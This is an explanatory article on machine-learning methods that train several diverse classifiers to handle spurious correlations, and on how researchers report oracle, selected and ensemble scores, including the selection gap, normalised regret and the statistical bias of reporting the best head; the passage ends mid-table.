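# Oracle and selected performance in methods that learn several diverse hypotheses

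## How one training set gives several hypotheses

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that a computer fits to labelled examples so that it can label new ones. Sometimes several classifiers fit the examples equally well, but ordinary training returns only one and doesn't reveal that others exist. A small family of methods, dating from 2021 to 2023, trains several classifiers on the same examples, makes them differ where the examples allow it, and keeps one for use. Researchers can report how well the best classifier in the set performs, but they need the test labels to identify it. They can also report the performance of the classifier a user would have chosen without those labels. The two numbers can differ because of how the set is trained.

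*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which introduces the DivDis method, gives an example in which every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal gets every training label right, and so does one that only checks the background. The two would label a photograph of a cow in a desert differently, but the training set has none. Anyone who finds the animal rule obviously correct is using knowledge of what the labels are for. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about photographs labelled by activity. The same pictures and labels could equally be used to train a classifier to recognise places.

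Each function that fits the training labels is a hypothesis. The labelled training examples are the source data, and the examples the classifier must later classify are the target data. In Lee and colleagues' setting, source and target mix the same groups in different proportions, so cows on sand may be absent from the source and common in the target.

Underspecification is the situation in which several hypotheses fit the source data equally well but differ on target data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the word to a whole training pipeline, which is underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance in the training domain. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, base their definition on the number of ways to fit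 the data that lead to different predictions outside the training distribution. Lee and colleagues write the set of candidates as

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ holds all functions the model can represent, $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the expected loss of $f$ on the source distribution $p$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The animal rule and the background rule both belong to this set.

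Not every bad shortcut comes from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that the picture of the skin lacks, in which case the classifier with the best source accuracy has to use it, and one that ignores it is less accurate on the source data. In the cow and camel case, the intended rule is one of several that share the best source accuracy.

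The hardest case is a complete spurious correlation, in which an unintended feature predicts every source label as well as the intended one does. If one cow in twenty stood on sand, the background rule would misclassify those photographs. Without such exceptions, it can reach zero loss.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure, so much of the literature reports worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup of test data where the model does worst. Suppose the target data contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The background rule scores 100% on two of these groups and 0% on the other two. Its average accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, but its worst-group accuracy of 0% shows that it is systematically wrong on at least one group.

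### Why ordinary training keeps finding the same rule

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts one model until its average loss on the source data is low. That objective favours neither the animal rule nor the background rule, but the optimiser tends to find the simplest rule that achieves low loss.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made this tendency precise in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone, so a feature that needs one straight cut is simpler than one that needs four. They trained networks on data sets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predict the label perfectly, then scrambled features across the test examples. Scrambling the simple feature reduced accuracy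 to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones left it essentially unchanged, so the networks had relied on the simple feature alone.

It is less certain how far this extends beyond constructed data. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because "feature" had no general definition. They give a rigorous definition and analysis for networks with one hidden layer.

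Training an ensemble, meaning several networks with different random starting weights (different "seeds"), does not reliably produce a network that learns another rule. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles can fail to help because every member has the same bias. Teney and colleagues add that changing the architecture, hyperparameters or data order does not prevent training from converging to very similar solutions either.

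D'Amour and colleagues seem to report the opposite, that pipelines identical except for the seed can produce predictors that use different shortcuts. Both findings can be true. A new seed may move a network from one shortcut to another, at least where no single feature is much simpler than the rest, but nothing directs the network towards the feature the user wants. If one feature, such as the background, is far simpler than the others, networks trained from a hundred different seeds may all rely on it.

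### Three ways to make hypotheses differ

Diversification is the training stage that makes models agree on source labels and differ elsewhere. The three methods below all add a penalty to the ordinary loss to do this, but each uses a different definition of "differ".

**DivDis.** Lee and colleagues train one network with $N$ output layers, called heads, on top of shared layers. Each head $f_i$ represents one hypothesis. Besides the labelled source data, training uses target examples without labels. The objective is

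$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, C(f_i) + \lambda_2 B(f_i) \,\big] \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j).$$

The term $C$ is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, on source data, and it keeps every head accurate there. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the other terms. The term $I$ is the mutual information between the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$ of two heads on the unlabelled target data:

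$$I(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big).$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The formula compares how often each pair of outputs occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent. Its value is zero when one head's output carries no information about the other's.

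A head could also reach zero by giving every target image the same label. The remaining term, $B(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y))$, discourages this by pulling the overall share of each predicted label towards a share $p(y)$ that the user sets, such as the one in the source data.

Lee and colleagues favor independence over rewarding opposite answers, the simplest way to make two heads differ, because heads can disagree while using the same features. In the extreme case, flipping a classifier's output on every target image produces a classifier that disagrees with the original everywhere but uses exactly the same features of the input. For example, a classifier that relies on the background still relies on it after its labels are swapped.

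In the example with four equal groups of cows and camels, an animal head and a background head agree on half of the target photographs, and all four pairs of outputs occur equally often, so their mutual information is zero. Two copies of the background head have a mutual information of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the maximum for two balanced labels. The same is true of a background head and its flipped version. The penalty therefore counts a flipped head as no more diverse than a copy, as Lee and colleagues intended.

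**D-BAT.** Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, chose disagreement instead. Their method, Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, trains separate networks one after another. The first, $h_1$, comes from ordinary training. The second minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \mathcal{L}(h_2(x), y) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{\tilde{x}} \mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}}(h_1, h_2),$$

in which the first sum runs over labelled source examples and the second over unlabelled examples $\tilde{x}$ from another distribution. For two classes the agreement term is

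$$\mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}}(h_1, h_2) = -\log\big(p_1^{(0)} p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)} p_2^{(0)}\big),$$

where $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that $h_1$ gives to class 0 on $\tilde{x}$, and so on. The quantity inside the logarithm is the chance that the models disagree if each draws its label independently. If both put 0.99 on "cow", the penalty is about 3.9. If the second model puts 0.99 on "camel" instead, the penalty drops to about 0.02. In a larger set, each new model pays this penalty against all the earlier ones.

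Pagliardini and colleagues train their models in sequence because training them together was unstable, tended to produce more complicated solutions, and could lose the ordinary ERM solution from the set. The simplest rule is worth keeping because nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious, so it may turn out to be the right one.

Training a second model to disagree with the first on unlabelled data has also been proved to work in a small case. Suppose colour and shape, each coded 0 or 1, both match the label on all source data, and the first model has learned colour. In the unlabelled data, colour and shape always differ. Where colour is 1 and shape is 0, the first model outputs 1, so the second must output 0 to disagree, which matches the shape. The same holds in the reverse case, so the second model has to follow shape.

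That proof shows the source of the disagreement with DivDis. On data where colour and shape always conflict, a colour classifier and a shape classifier always give opposite answers, so their mutual information is at its maximum. Pagliardini and colleagues conclude that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure to use". The objection is sound for such data, but it does not apply when the unlabelled set contains all four combinations of colour and shape in equal numbers, because the two classifiers are then independent. Lee and colleagues describe a target set of that kind for the toy problem in dispute. Neither measure is right in general, and the better choice for a task depends on what the unlabelled data contains.

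**Input gradients.** Teney and colleagues use no unlabelled data at all. (Lee and colleagues list the method among those that do, but the penalty as defined needs only training points.) A collection of small classifiers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ trains in parallel, usually on top of a shared feature extractor that turns an image into a vector $h$. For each pair the method computes

$$\delta_{g_i, g_j}(h) = \nabla_h g_i^{\star}(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j^{\star}(h),$$

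where $g_i^{\star}$ is the score of the class that $g_i$ ranks highest. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i^{\star}$ records which parts of the input would change that score, and by how much. When two gradients point the same way, the classifiers are sensitive to the same things. The full objective adds these products to the classification losses:

$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(g_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \delta_{g_i, g_j}(h^k),$$

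with $\mathcal{R}(g_i)$ the ordinary training loss of classifier $i$ and $k$ running over training examples. The labels pin down what each classifier outputs at the training points, while the penalty gives them different slopes there, so their predictions drift apart on inputs further away.

Training order matters here too, but this method favors training the models in parallel. Teney and colleagues first trained them sequentially, but gave that up because each new model moved only slightly, for instance to another pixel of the same digit. Pagliardini and colleagues object that two networks can have perpendicular gradients in many ways while still encoding identical information. That seems to be a weakness of comparing gradients rather than predictions, though the method has the advantage of not requiring target examples before training.

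### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from data that the researchers built to contain both an intended feature and a spurious one, so they know what both are.

Waterbirds consists of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, which gives four groups. In the standard version, 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background. Lee and colleagues made Waterbirds-CC (complete correlation) by removing the mismatched examples from the source data and leaving the target data mixed.

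CelebA holds over 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 annotated attributes. Lee and colleagues used it to build four CelebA-CC tasks. For each task, they picked one attribute as the label and another as the spurious feature, then deleted every source photograph that broke the pairing. In one task, the label is a slightly open mouth and the spurious feature is lipstick. They built MultiNLI-CC the same way from text. Its task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is negation words such as "never", which are paired with contradiction.

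Each image in Shah and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR dataset joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In the source data, zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks. In the target data, digits and photographs are paired at random, and the photograph determines the label. Pagliardini and colleagues use a nearly identical dataset called M/C-Dominoes.

The four-block collages of Teney and colleagues are two-by-two grids containing a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, each block predicts the label. Each of the four test sets keeps a different block informative and randomises the other three, so no single block counts as the correct one.

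Some datasets have a less artificial shift between training and test data. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that is absent from the source data. BAR, the biased activity recognition set, contains images of six activities, with typical places in the training images and other places in the test images. For example, the training images of climbing show rock and the test images show ice. PACS contains seven kinds of object in art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, with one style held out for testing. Office-Home contains 65 kinds of item in four visual domains.

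### What source accuracy cannot settle

Once diversification has worked, every head has low source loss, because the objective required it. New source examples therefore do not help to choose among the heads. As Lee and colleagues point out, any two members of the near-optimal set make nearly identical predictions on the source distribution when $\varepsilon$ is small, so a held-out validation set from that distribution gives them nearly identical scores. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that, even with unlimited training data from several environments, the stable features can be impossible to identify if the spurious feature does not vary distinguishably between those environments.

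Choosing among the hypotheses therefore requires information that source accuracy does not provide. DivDis usually gets it from a few target labels, but a person who knows the task might instead check which part of an image each head responds to. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their method can train on ordinary labelled examples alone because it postpones the need for further information until someone has to pick a model.

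## The oracle score, the selected score and the gap between them

Suppose training has produced $N$ heads, $f_1, \dots, f_N$, and the target test set contains $n$ labelled examples. Let $c_{ik}$ equal 1 if head $i$ labels example $k$ correctly, and 0 otherwise. The test accuracy of head $i$ is then

$$A_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} c_{ik}.$$

Other measures, such as worst-group accuracy or a policy's average return in a game, can replace $A_i$ in everything that follows.

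The oracle score is the accuracy of the best head, identified with the test labels:

$$O = \max_i A_i.$$

A user without those labels needs some other procedure, such as labelling a few target examples and keeping the head that gets most of them right. If the user draws those examples at random, a different draw may favour a different head, so the procedure picks head $i$ with some probability $p_i$. The selected score is the accuracy it earns on average:

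$$S = \sum_i p_i A_i.$$

The examples used to select a hypothesis must be separate from those used to compute $S$, because otherwise the selection uses test labels.

The mean-head score, $M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_i$, is the selected score of a procedure that picks a head uniformly at random. A procedure with $S$ below $M$ therefore does worse than random selection.

The selection gap is the oracle score minus the selected score:

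$$G = O - S = \sum_i p_i\,(O - A_i).$$

The sum on the right shows that the gap depends on how often the procedure picks a worse head and how much worse that head is. Lee and colleagues point out that their three selection methods lead to the same final performance "as long as the best head is selected". $G$ measures the performance lost when a procedure selects a worse one.

The ensemble score involves no selection at all. It is the accuracy of the label that results from combining all the heads, either by a vote or by adding up their predicted probabilities. If $q_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that head $i$ gives to label $y$ on input $x$, the second version is

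$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_y \sum_i q_i(y \mid x_k) = y_k\Big].$$

The combined predictor is not one of the heads, so $E$ can be higher than $O$. In *Discriminating Similar Languages* (2016), a plurality vote among 22 systems for telling closely related languages apart scored 96.04%, compared with 95.54% for the best single system. Voting is riskier with heads trained to differ. If two heads give opposite answers, adding their probabilities selects the more confident head's answer.

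### Where the lost points go

In an invented example, three heads have test accuracies of 88%, 61% and 47%, and a procedure picks them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle score | largest of 88, 61, 47 | 88 |
| Selected score | 0.7 × 88 + 0.2 × 61 + 0.1 × 47 | 78.5 |
| Selection gap | 88 − 78.5 | 9.5 |
| Mean-head score | (88 + 61 + 47) / 3 | 65.3 |

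Of the 9.5-point gap, 5.4 points come from picking the 61% head (0.2 × 27) and 4.1 from picking the 47% head (0.1 × 41). The procedure picks the worst head half as often as the middle one, but those picks add about three quarters as much to the gap.

Seven in ten users of this procedure get a classifier with 88% accuracy, and the other three get one with 61% or less, so no user gets the average of 78.5%. A user who will run the procedure only once learns more from the probabilities $p_i$ than from that average.

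The distance from a perfect score splits into two parts:

$$100 - S = (100 - O) + (O - S).$$

Here that is 21.5 = 12 + 9.5. No head in the set gets the first 12 points, so better selection cannot recover them. Recovering them would require better training, better features or more heads. Heads in the set do get the other 9.5 points, but the selection procedure doesn't choose those heads.

*K2P* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to instructions for a small language model. Its method writes several instructions, keeps them in an archive and picks one for use. The paper measures the shortfall from the best accuracy that any permitted instruction could reach, rather than from a perfect score. This is fairer when the model can't answer some questions, though that best accuracy is unknown in practice.

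Both kinds of loss appear in the results for one such model. On a question set called QuaRTz, the best instruction in each archive averaged 83.59% and the instructions picked by the selection procedure averaged 81.59%, so selection lost two points. On TabMWP, a set of maths questions about tables, both averages were 68.70%. A rival method that used the correct answers to build its instructions reached 71.83%. Better selection from the same archives could not have closed that difference, because they contained no better instructions.

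A gap of 9.5 points means one thing when the heads range from 47% to 88% and another when they range from 78% to 88%. Normalised regret adjusts for this by dividing the gap by the range:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{O - S}{O - \min_i A_i}.$$

The ratio is 0 for a procedure that always picks the best head and 1 for one that always picks the worst. It is 9.5 / 41, or about 0.23, for the invented procedure and about 0.55 for a uniformly random choice from the same heads.

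*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare ways of choosing among trained image classifiers. It scores each classifier by the drop from training accuracy to accuracy on corrupted images, so lower scores are better and the formula is reversed. Over 26 sets of candidates, mean normalised regret was 0.394 for a random choice, 0.132 for the best selection rule and 0.435 for choosing by validation loss on clean images, which was slightly worse than chance.

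Dividing by the range also causes problems. If two heads score 88.0% and 87.5%, a procedure that always takes the worse one has a normalised regret of 1, the worst possible value, for a loss of half a point. Adding a fourth head that scores 5% to the invented set lowers the procedure's normalised regret from 0.23 to 0.11, even though the procedure never picks that head and every user gets the same result as before. When all candidates tie, the formula divides zero by zero. Nakai and colleagues assign zero in that case, so a set of identical and useless heads gets a perfect value.

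The choice of candidates can also change which procedure looks better. Nakai and colleagues' main analysis keeps only classifiers with a training loss below a threshold that they did not fix in advance, and they report that some comparisons change when they remove the threshold. It is therefore safest to report normalised regret alongside the gap in points and the oracle score, since normalised regret does not show how good the best head is.

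### Four different oracles

"Oracle" has at least four meanings in this literature, and they can give scores tens of points apart on the same predictions. The oracle score $O$ uses one head for the whole test set, so a user could in principle match it by picking the right head once, through luck or good information.

A researcher can also pick the best head separately for each subgroup. Let $A_i(g)$ be the accuracy of head $i$ on subgroup $g$, and $w_g$ that subgroup's share of the test set. The result is $\sum_g w_g \max_i A_i(g)$, which is at least as high as $O$. For worst-group accuracy the order of the two operations matters:

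$$\max_i \min_g A_i(g) \;\le\; \min_g \max_i A_i(g).$$

The left side is the worst-group accuracy of a single head. The right side allows a different head for each group, and the difference can be as large as 100 percentage points. In the cow and camel example, the background head is right on two of the four groups and its flipped version is right on the other two. Picking the correct head for each group gives 100% accuracy on all four, although each head has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

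Even when choosing one head for the whole test set, the researcher has to decide which metric defines the best head. Suppose one head has an average accuracy of 80% and a worst-group accuracy of 40%, and another has 75% and 70%. The reported worst-group accuracy is 40% if the researcher chooses the head by average accuracy and 70% if they choose it by worst-group accuracy.

A third meaning applies when no single feature is intended. On their collages, Teney and colleagues report the best model's score separately for each of the four blocks. Each score is an ordinary oracle score if that block is the intended feature. The average of the four reflects how many features the set of models covers, and usually no single model achieves that average.

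The most generous oracle picks a new head for every example. It counts an example as correct if any head gets it right:

$$O_{\text{ex}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \max_i c_{ik} = 1 - P(\text{all heads wrong}).$$

The maximum is now inside the sum, whereas in $O$ it is outside. In this invented table, three heads label six photographs. The first three photographs belong to group A and the other three to group B. A 1 marks a correct label.

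| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Head 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Head 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Best head per example | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Each head is right on half the examples, and so is a majority vote. Picking the best head for each group gives 67%, because one head gets two out of three examples right in group A and another does in group B. Picking the best head for each example gives 100%.

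Real classifiers can behave much like this. *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) describes five simple classifiers on a two-class problem, each limited to one straight boundary. The best had an accuracy of 53.5%, but at least one was right on 99.5% of the test examples. Guessing would do nearly as well, since five independent coin tosses would include at least one correct answer on 31 examples out of 32, or 96.9%. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) warns that chance hits of this sort exaggerate the per-example oracle. In the extreme case, any two-class classifier and its exact opposite together reach 100%, whatever either has learned.

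The per-example figure is a valid ceiling for methods that can choose a different predictor for each input. *SpecLook* (2026) proves that a rule returning one of two models' answers cannot be right more often than $1 - P(\text{both wrong})$. Improving one of the models can lower this ceiling. In the paper's experiments, the second model was correct on 204 more questions when it also answered from one particular view of the input, called the glimpse. But 26 fewer questions had at least one correct answer, because the second model's errors overlapped more with the first model's.

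A learned selector may not get close to the per-example oracle. In *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*, Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues (2026) found that the per-example oracle scored 9.7 points above the best single predictor of student dropout, but none of their learned selectors recovered any of that difference. A procedure that uses one head for every example could not have recovered any of it, because its score cannot exceed $O$.

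Some methods train directly for the per-example oracle. *Auxiliary Class Based Multiple Choice Learning* (2021) gives the loss that this family of methods shares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{oracle}} = \sum_k \min_i \ell\big(y_k, f_i(x_k)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. Only the best model on each example counts. In the version in *Stochastic Multiple Choice Learning for Training Diverse Deep Ensembles* (2016), each example updates only the model that currently has the lowest error on it, so the models become specialists. DivDis, D-BAT and the input-gradient method instead require every head to fit all the source data. An "oracle accuracy" from multiple choice learning is therefore not comparable with an oracle score from those three, even if the data set is the same.

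### Why the best observed score is too high

$A_i$ is measured on a test set of $n$ examples, so it only estimates $\theta_i$, the accuracy head $i$ would have on unlimited data from the target distribution. The estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{\theta_i(1-\theta_i)/n}$. For a head chosen in advance, the errors average out over repeated test sets, but the highest score tends to overestimate its head's accuracy, because luck on these particular examples helps a head score highest.

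*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates the effect with classifiers that predict tosses of a fair coin. Each classifier has a 0.0002 chance of getting at least 18 of 20 tosses right, but among 1,000 independent classifiers, the chance that at least one does so is 0.18. That classifier would appear to be at least 90% accurate if it were reported alone, but its expected accuracy on new tosses would be 50%.

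If all $N$ heads have the same true accuracy $\theta$ and make independent errors, the expected best score is approximately

$$E[\max_i A_i] \approx \theta + m_N \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}},$$

where $m_N$ is the expected largest value among $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Take sixteen heads with a true accuracy of 60%, scored on 400 examples. The standard error is 2.45 points and $m_{16}$ is about 1.77, so the expected best score is about 64.3%.

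None of these heads is better than 60%. Any selection procedure scores 60% on average, so the measured selection gap is 4.3 points while the true gap is zero. Anyone who trusted the measured gap might use labels to develop a better selection procedure, which could not raise the average score.

Using only two heads reduces the bias to 1.4 points, and using 1,600 test examples instead of 400 halves the bias. It also shrinks when the heads' true accuracies differ. In the invented set with heads at 88%, 61% and 47%, the top two are 27 points apart, about nine standard errors of their difference on 400 examples, so the same head scores highest practically every time and the bias is negligible. Even small differences reduce the bias. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 classifiers on 3,000 examples, with a best true accuracy of 90%. The expected best score was 91.73% when all the classifiers were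 equally good and 91.29% when their true accuracies were spread over 2.5 points.

Worst-group accuracy is harder to interpret because subgroups can be small. On a subgroup of 100 examples, the best of sixteen heads, each with a true accuracy of 60%, would be expected to score nearly 69%. However, taking the minimum over subgroups biases the score downward. One head with a true accuracy of 60% on each of four such subgroups has an expected worst-group score of about 55%. An oracle worst-group score contains both biases, and which one is larger depends on the numbers of heads and groups.

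### Heads that share a test set

The calculation with sixteen heads assumed independent errors, but in practice all the heads face the same 400 examples. If some of those examples are unusually hard for everyone, all the scores fall together and the winner gains nothing. When every pair of heads has a correlation of $\rho$ between their correct and incorrect answers, the bias is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$:

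$$E[\max_i A_i] \approx \theta + m_N \sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)\,\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}.$$

Ordinary models are strongly correlated in this way. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the test images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. If the models were equally accurate, this would mean a correlation of about 0.6. In the sixteen-head example, that correlation would lower the expected best score from 64.3% to about 62.7%. The paper offers this similarity as one reason why researchers have reused popular test sets for years with little visible overfitting.

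In Møllersen and Holsbø's simulation of equally good classifiers, a pairwise correlation of 0.36 lowered the expected best score from 91.73% to 91.40% but nearly doubled its standard deviation. The upper end of the 95% interval hardly moved, from 92.13% to 92.07%, so a single best score can still overstate accuracy by almost as much as it could without the correlation.

Diversified heads are less likely to have this protection, because their training is designed to remove the agreement that provides it. Two heads that always give opposite answers have a correlation of −1, for which the formula gives a larger bias than for independent heads. If both have a true accuracy of 50%, the better one will score about 52.0% on 400 examples, compared with 51.4% if they were independent.

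A researcher can remove the bias in the chosen head's score by picking the best head on one half of the test data and reporting its accuracy on the other half. In the sixteen-head example, the accuracy on the second half averages 60%, the true value. The estimate is noisier, because the standard error on 200 examples is 3.5 points instead of 2.45. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of that precision. The head chosen on the first half may also not be the best one, so the result tends to slightly underestimate the best true accuracy in the set.

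Zhang and colleagues apply half of this remedy. They choose an instruction using reserved questions and score it on the test questions, so its score is free of this bias. However, they use the same test questions both to identify the best instruction in each archive and to score it. They report an average loss from selection of 1.08 points over 24 archives. With 12 candidates per archive and between 510 and 1,000 test questions, some of that loss is probably due to chance inflating the best scores.

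Teney and colleagues took the PACS model with the highest test accuracy on art paintings and used it to detect horses and people in images from another data set, VLCS. Its area under the ROC curve, a ranking measure, was 79.66, compared with 74.57 for the best of 64 models trained without the diversity penalty. This makes it unlikely that the model did better on PACS by luck alone, but it does not correct the PACS accuracy itself, because the VLCS test uses different images and a different task.

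### One maximum per seed, or one over everything

Researchers usually repeat training with several random seeds. If $A_{ri}$ is the accuracy of head $i$ in run $r$, and there are $R$ runs, two different oracle scores are available:

$$\bar{O} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r \max_i A_{ri} \qquad \text{and} \qquad O_{\text{all}} = \max_{r,i} A_{ri}.$$

Consider three invented runs with two heads each.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Best head |
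|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 88 | 47 | 88 |
| Seed 2 | 50 | 84 | 84 |
| Seed 3 | 62 | 58 | 62 |

Taking the maximum in each run and then averaging gives 78, the score someone who trains once can expect from perfect selection. This average includes the third run, in which neither head learned a good rule. Taking a single maximum over all six heads gives 88, the score from training three times and selecting perfectly among all the heads.

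Both oracle scores can be legitimate, but the selected score has to come from the same pool as the oracle score it is compared with. Suppose a procedure picks one head per run and averages 74%. The gap is 4 points against the first oracle score and 14 points against the second, but most of the 14-point gap reflects the extra training runs.

Averaging each column before taking the maximum gives 66.7, which is not a useful measure because head numbers are arbitrary in each run. The head that learns the animal may be head 1 under one seed and head 2 under another, so a column average mixes different hypotheses.

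Averaging over more seeds does not remove the upward bias either. With sixteen equal heads per run, the maximum in each of five runs has an expected value of 64.3%, and so does the average of the five. The standard deviation over seeds does not reveal this bias because it measures only how much the runs vary. Taking one maximum over all 80 heads would increase the bias, with an expected value of about 65.9% if the heads' errors are independent. Teney and colleagues report the average over five runs, so their best-model scores avoid that further inflation.

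## Papers that report the best model in the set

A "best model" score can be different things in different papers. It is an oracle score if the researchers chose the best model by comparing all the models on the test labels, and a selected score if they chose it using separate validation data. The validation data may still come from the same distribution as the test set. When reading such a score, it helps to know who or what picked the model, with which labels, and where those labels came from.

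Two later papers extend the work on input gradients and D-BAT. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) trains sets of up to 50 classifiers on ImageNet. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, a training method that makes two heads disagree on only some of the target examples. (An agent for the video game CoinRun is also called ACE.)

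| Paper | Score reported | Who or what picks the model | Labels used | Other scores given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teney and colleagues, BAR and PACS | Best of 64 models | The researchers | Test labels | Mean and ensemble |
| Teney and colleagues, collages | Best of 8 to 96 models, separately for each block | The researchers, once per block | Test labels for that block | Each winner's accuracy on the other blocks |
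| Rubinstein and colleagues | Best of 5 or 50 models, separately for each test set | The researchers | Test labels | Ensemble and weight average |
| Pagliardini and colleagues | Better of two models | Validation accuracy | Labelled validation data, mostly similar to the test data | Two-model ensemble, on three of six datasets |
| Daniels and colleagues | Both heads, each on the label it matches | The researchers | Test labels | Worst-group accuracy |

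### The best of 64 models

For BAR and PACS, Teney and colleagues trained 64 small classifiers on features from a pretrained network. They report the mean accuracy of the 64, the accuracy of an ensemble that sums their predicted scores, and the accuracy of the classifier that does best on the test labels. They report the same three numbers for a baseline of 64 classifiers that differ only in their random seed, so the best baseline classifier is also chosen using the test labels.

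| Test data | Training | Mean | Ensemble | Best | Best minus mean | Best minus ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | Seeds only | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| BAR | Diversity penalty | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| PACS | Seeds only | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| PACS | Diversity penalty | 82.9 | 82.5 | 84.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The comparison between 84.2 and 82.9 therefore comes from PACS. Both numbers are averages over four rounds, each of which holds out a different style for testing. Every round has its own training data and 64 models, so choosing a new model for each style is legitimate. The best score rose from 78.7 to 81.1 on cartoons, from 85.1 to 86.5 on art paintings and from 71.7 to 72.8 on sketches, but stayed at 96.2 on photographs.

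The penalty raised the best score by 1.3 points and the mean by 0.9, so most of the gain in the best score does not depend on choosing the right model. A model chosen at random from the diversified set is, on average, as accurate as the best of 64 ordinary models, selected using the test labels.

On BAR, the diversity penalty has a clearer advantage in the ensemble scores than in the best-model scores. Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large input gradients, and spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores, both have a best-model score of 67.0, almost the same as the diversity penalty's 67.1. The ensembles score 64.5 for Jacobian regularisation, 65.2 for spectral decoupling and 66.1 for the diversity penalty.

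The penalty that pushes models to differ also raises their average performance. Teney and colleagues explain that ordinary training already finds the simplest solutions, so models that differ from those tend to be more complex. They warn that more complex models do better on BAR but will not do so on every task.

The mean and ensemble scores depend on test labels too. Teney and colleagues used test accuracy to choose the weight of the diversity penalty on BAR and to decide when to stop training the feature extractor for PACS. They tuned the rival penalties on BAR the same way, which keeps that comparison fair, but the scores in all three columns are probably somewhat higher than a user without test labels would get.

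Teney and colleagues tested their best model for PACS art paintings on VLCS to rule out luck as the explanation for its PACS result. It scored 79.66, but they give no VLCS scores for the other 63 models in the diversified set. The penalty may have improved transfer for all 64, in which case the result shows little about the choice of the best model.

Among the other methods tested, a higher best score on PACS also did not reliably go with better transfer. Combining the diversity penalty with spectral decoupling gave a best PACS score of 86.08 but only 74.51 on VLCS, while one of the gradient penalties had a lower best PACS score, 85.16, and a higher VLCS score, 75.84. The diversity penalty alone still scored 3.4 points above the next method on VLCS, so luck on PACS is unlikely to explain its result.

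### Four winners on the collages

In the collage experiment, Teney and colleagues picked the best model separately for each of the four blocks. The last row of the table gives results for models trained on data in which only one block was informative, which shows how well this small network can learn each block.

| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
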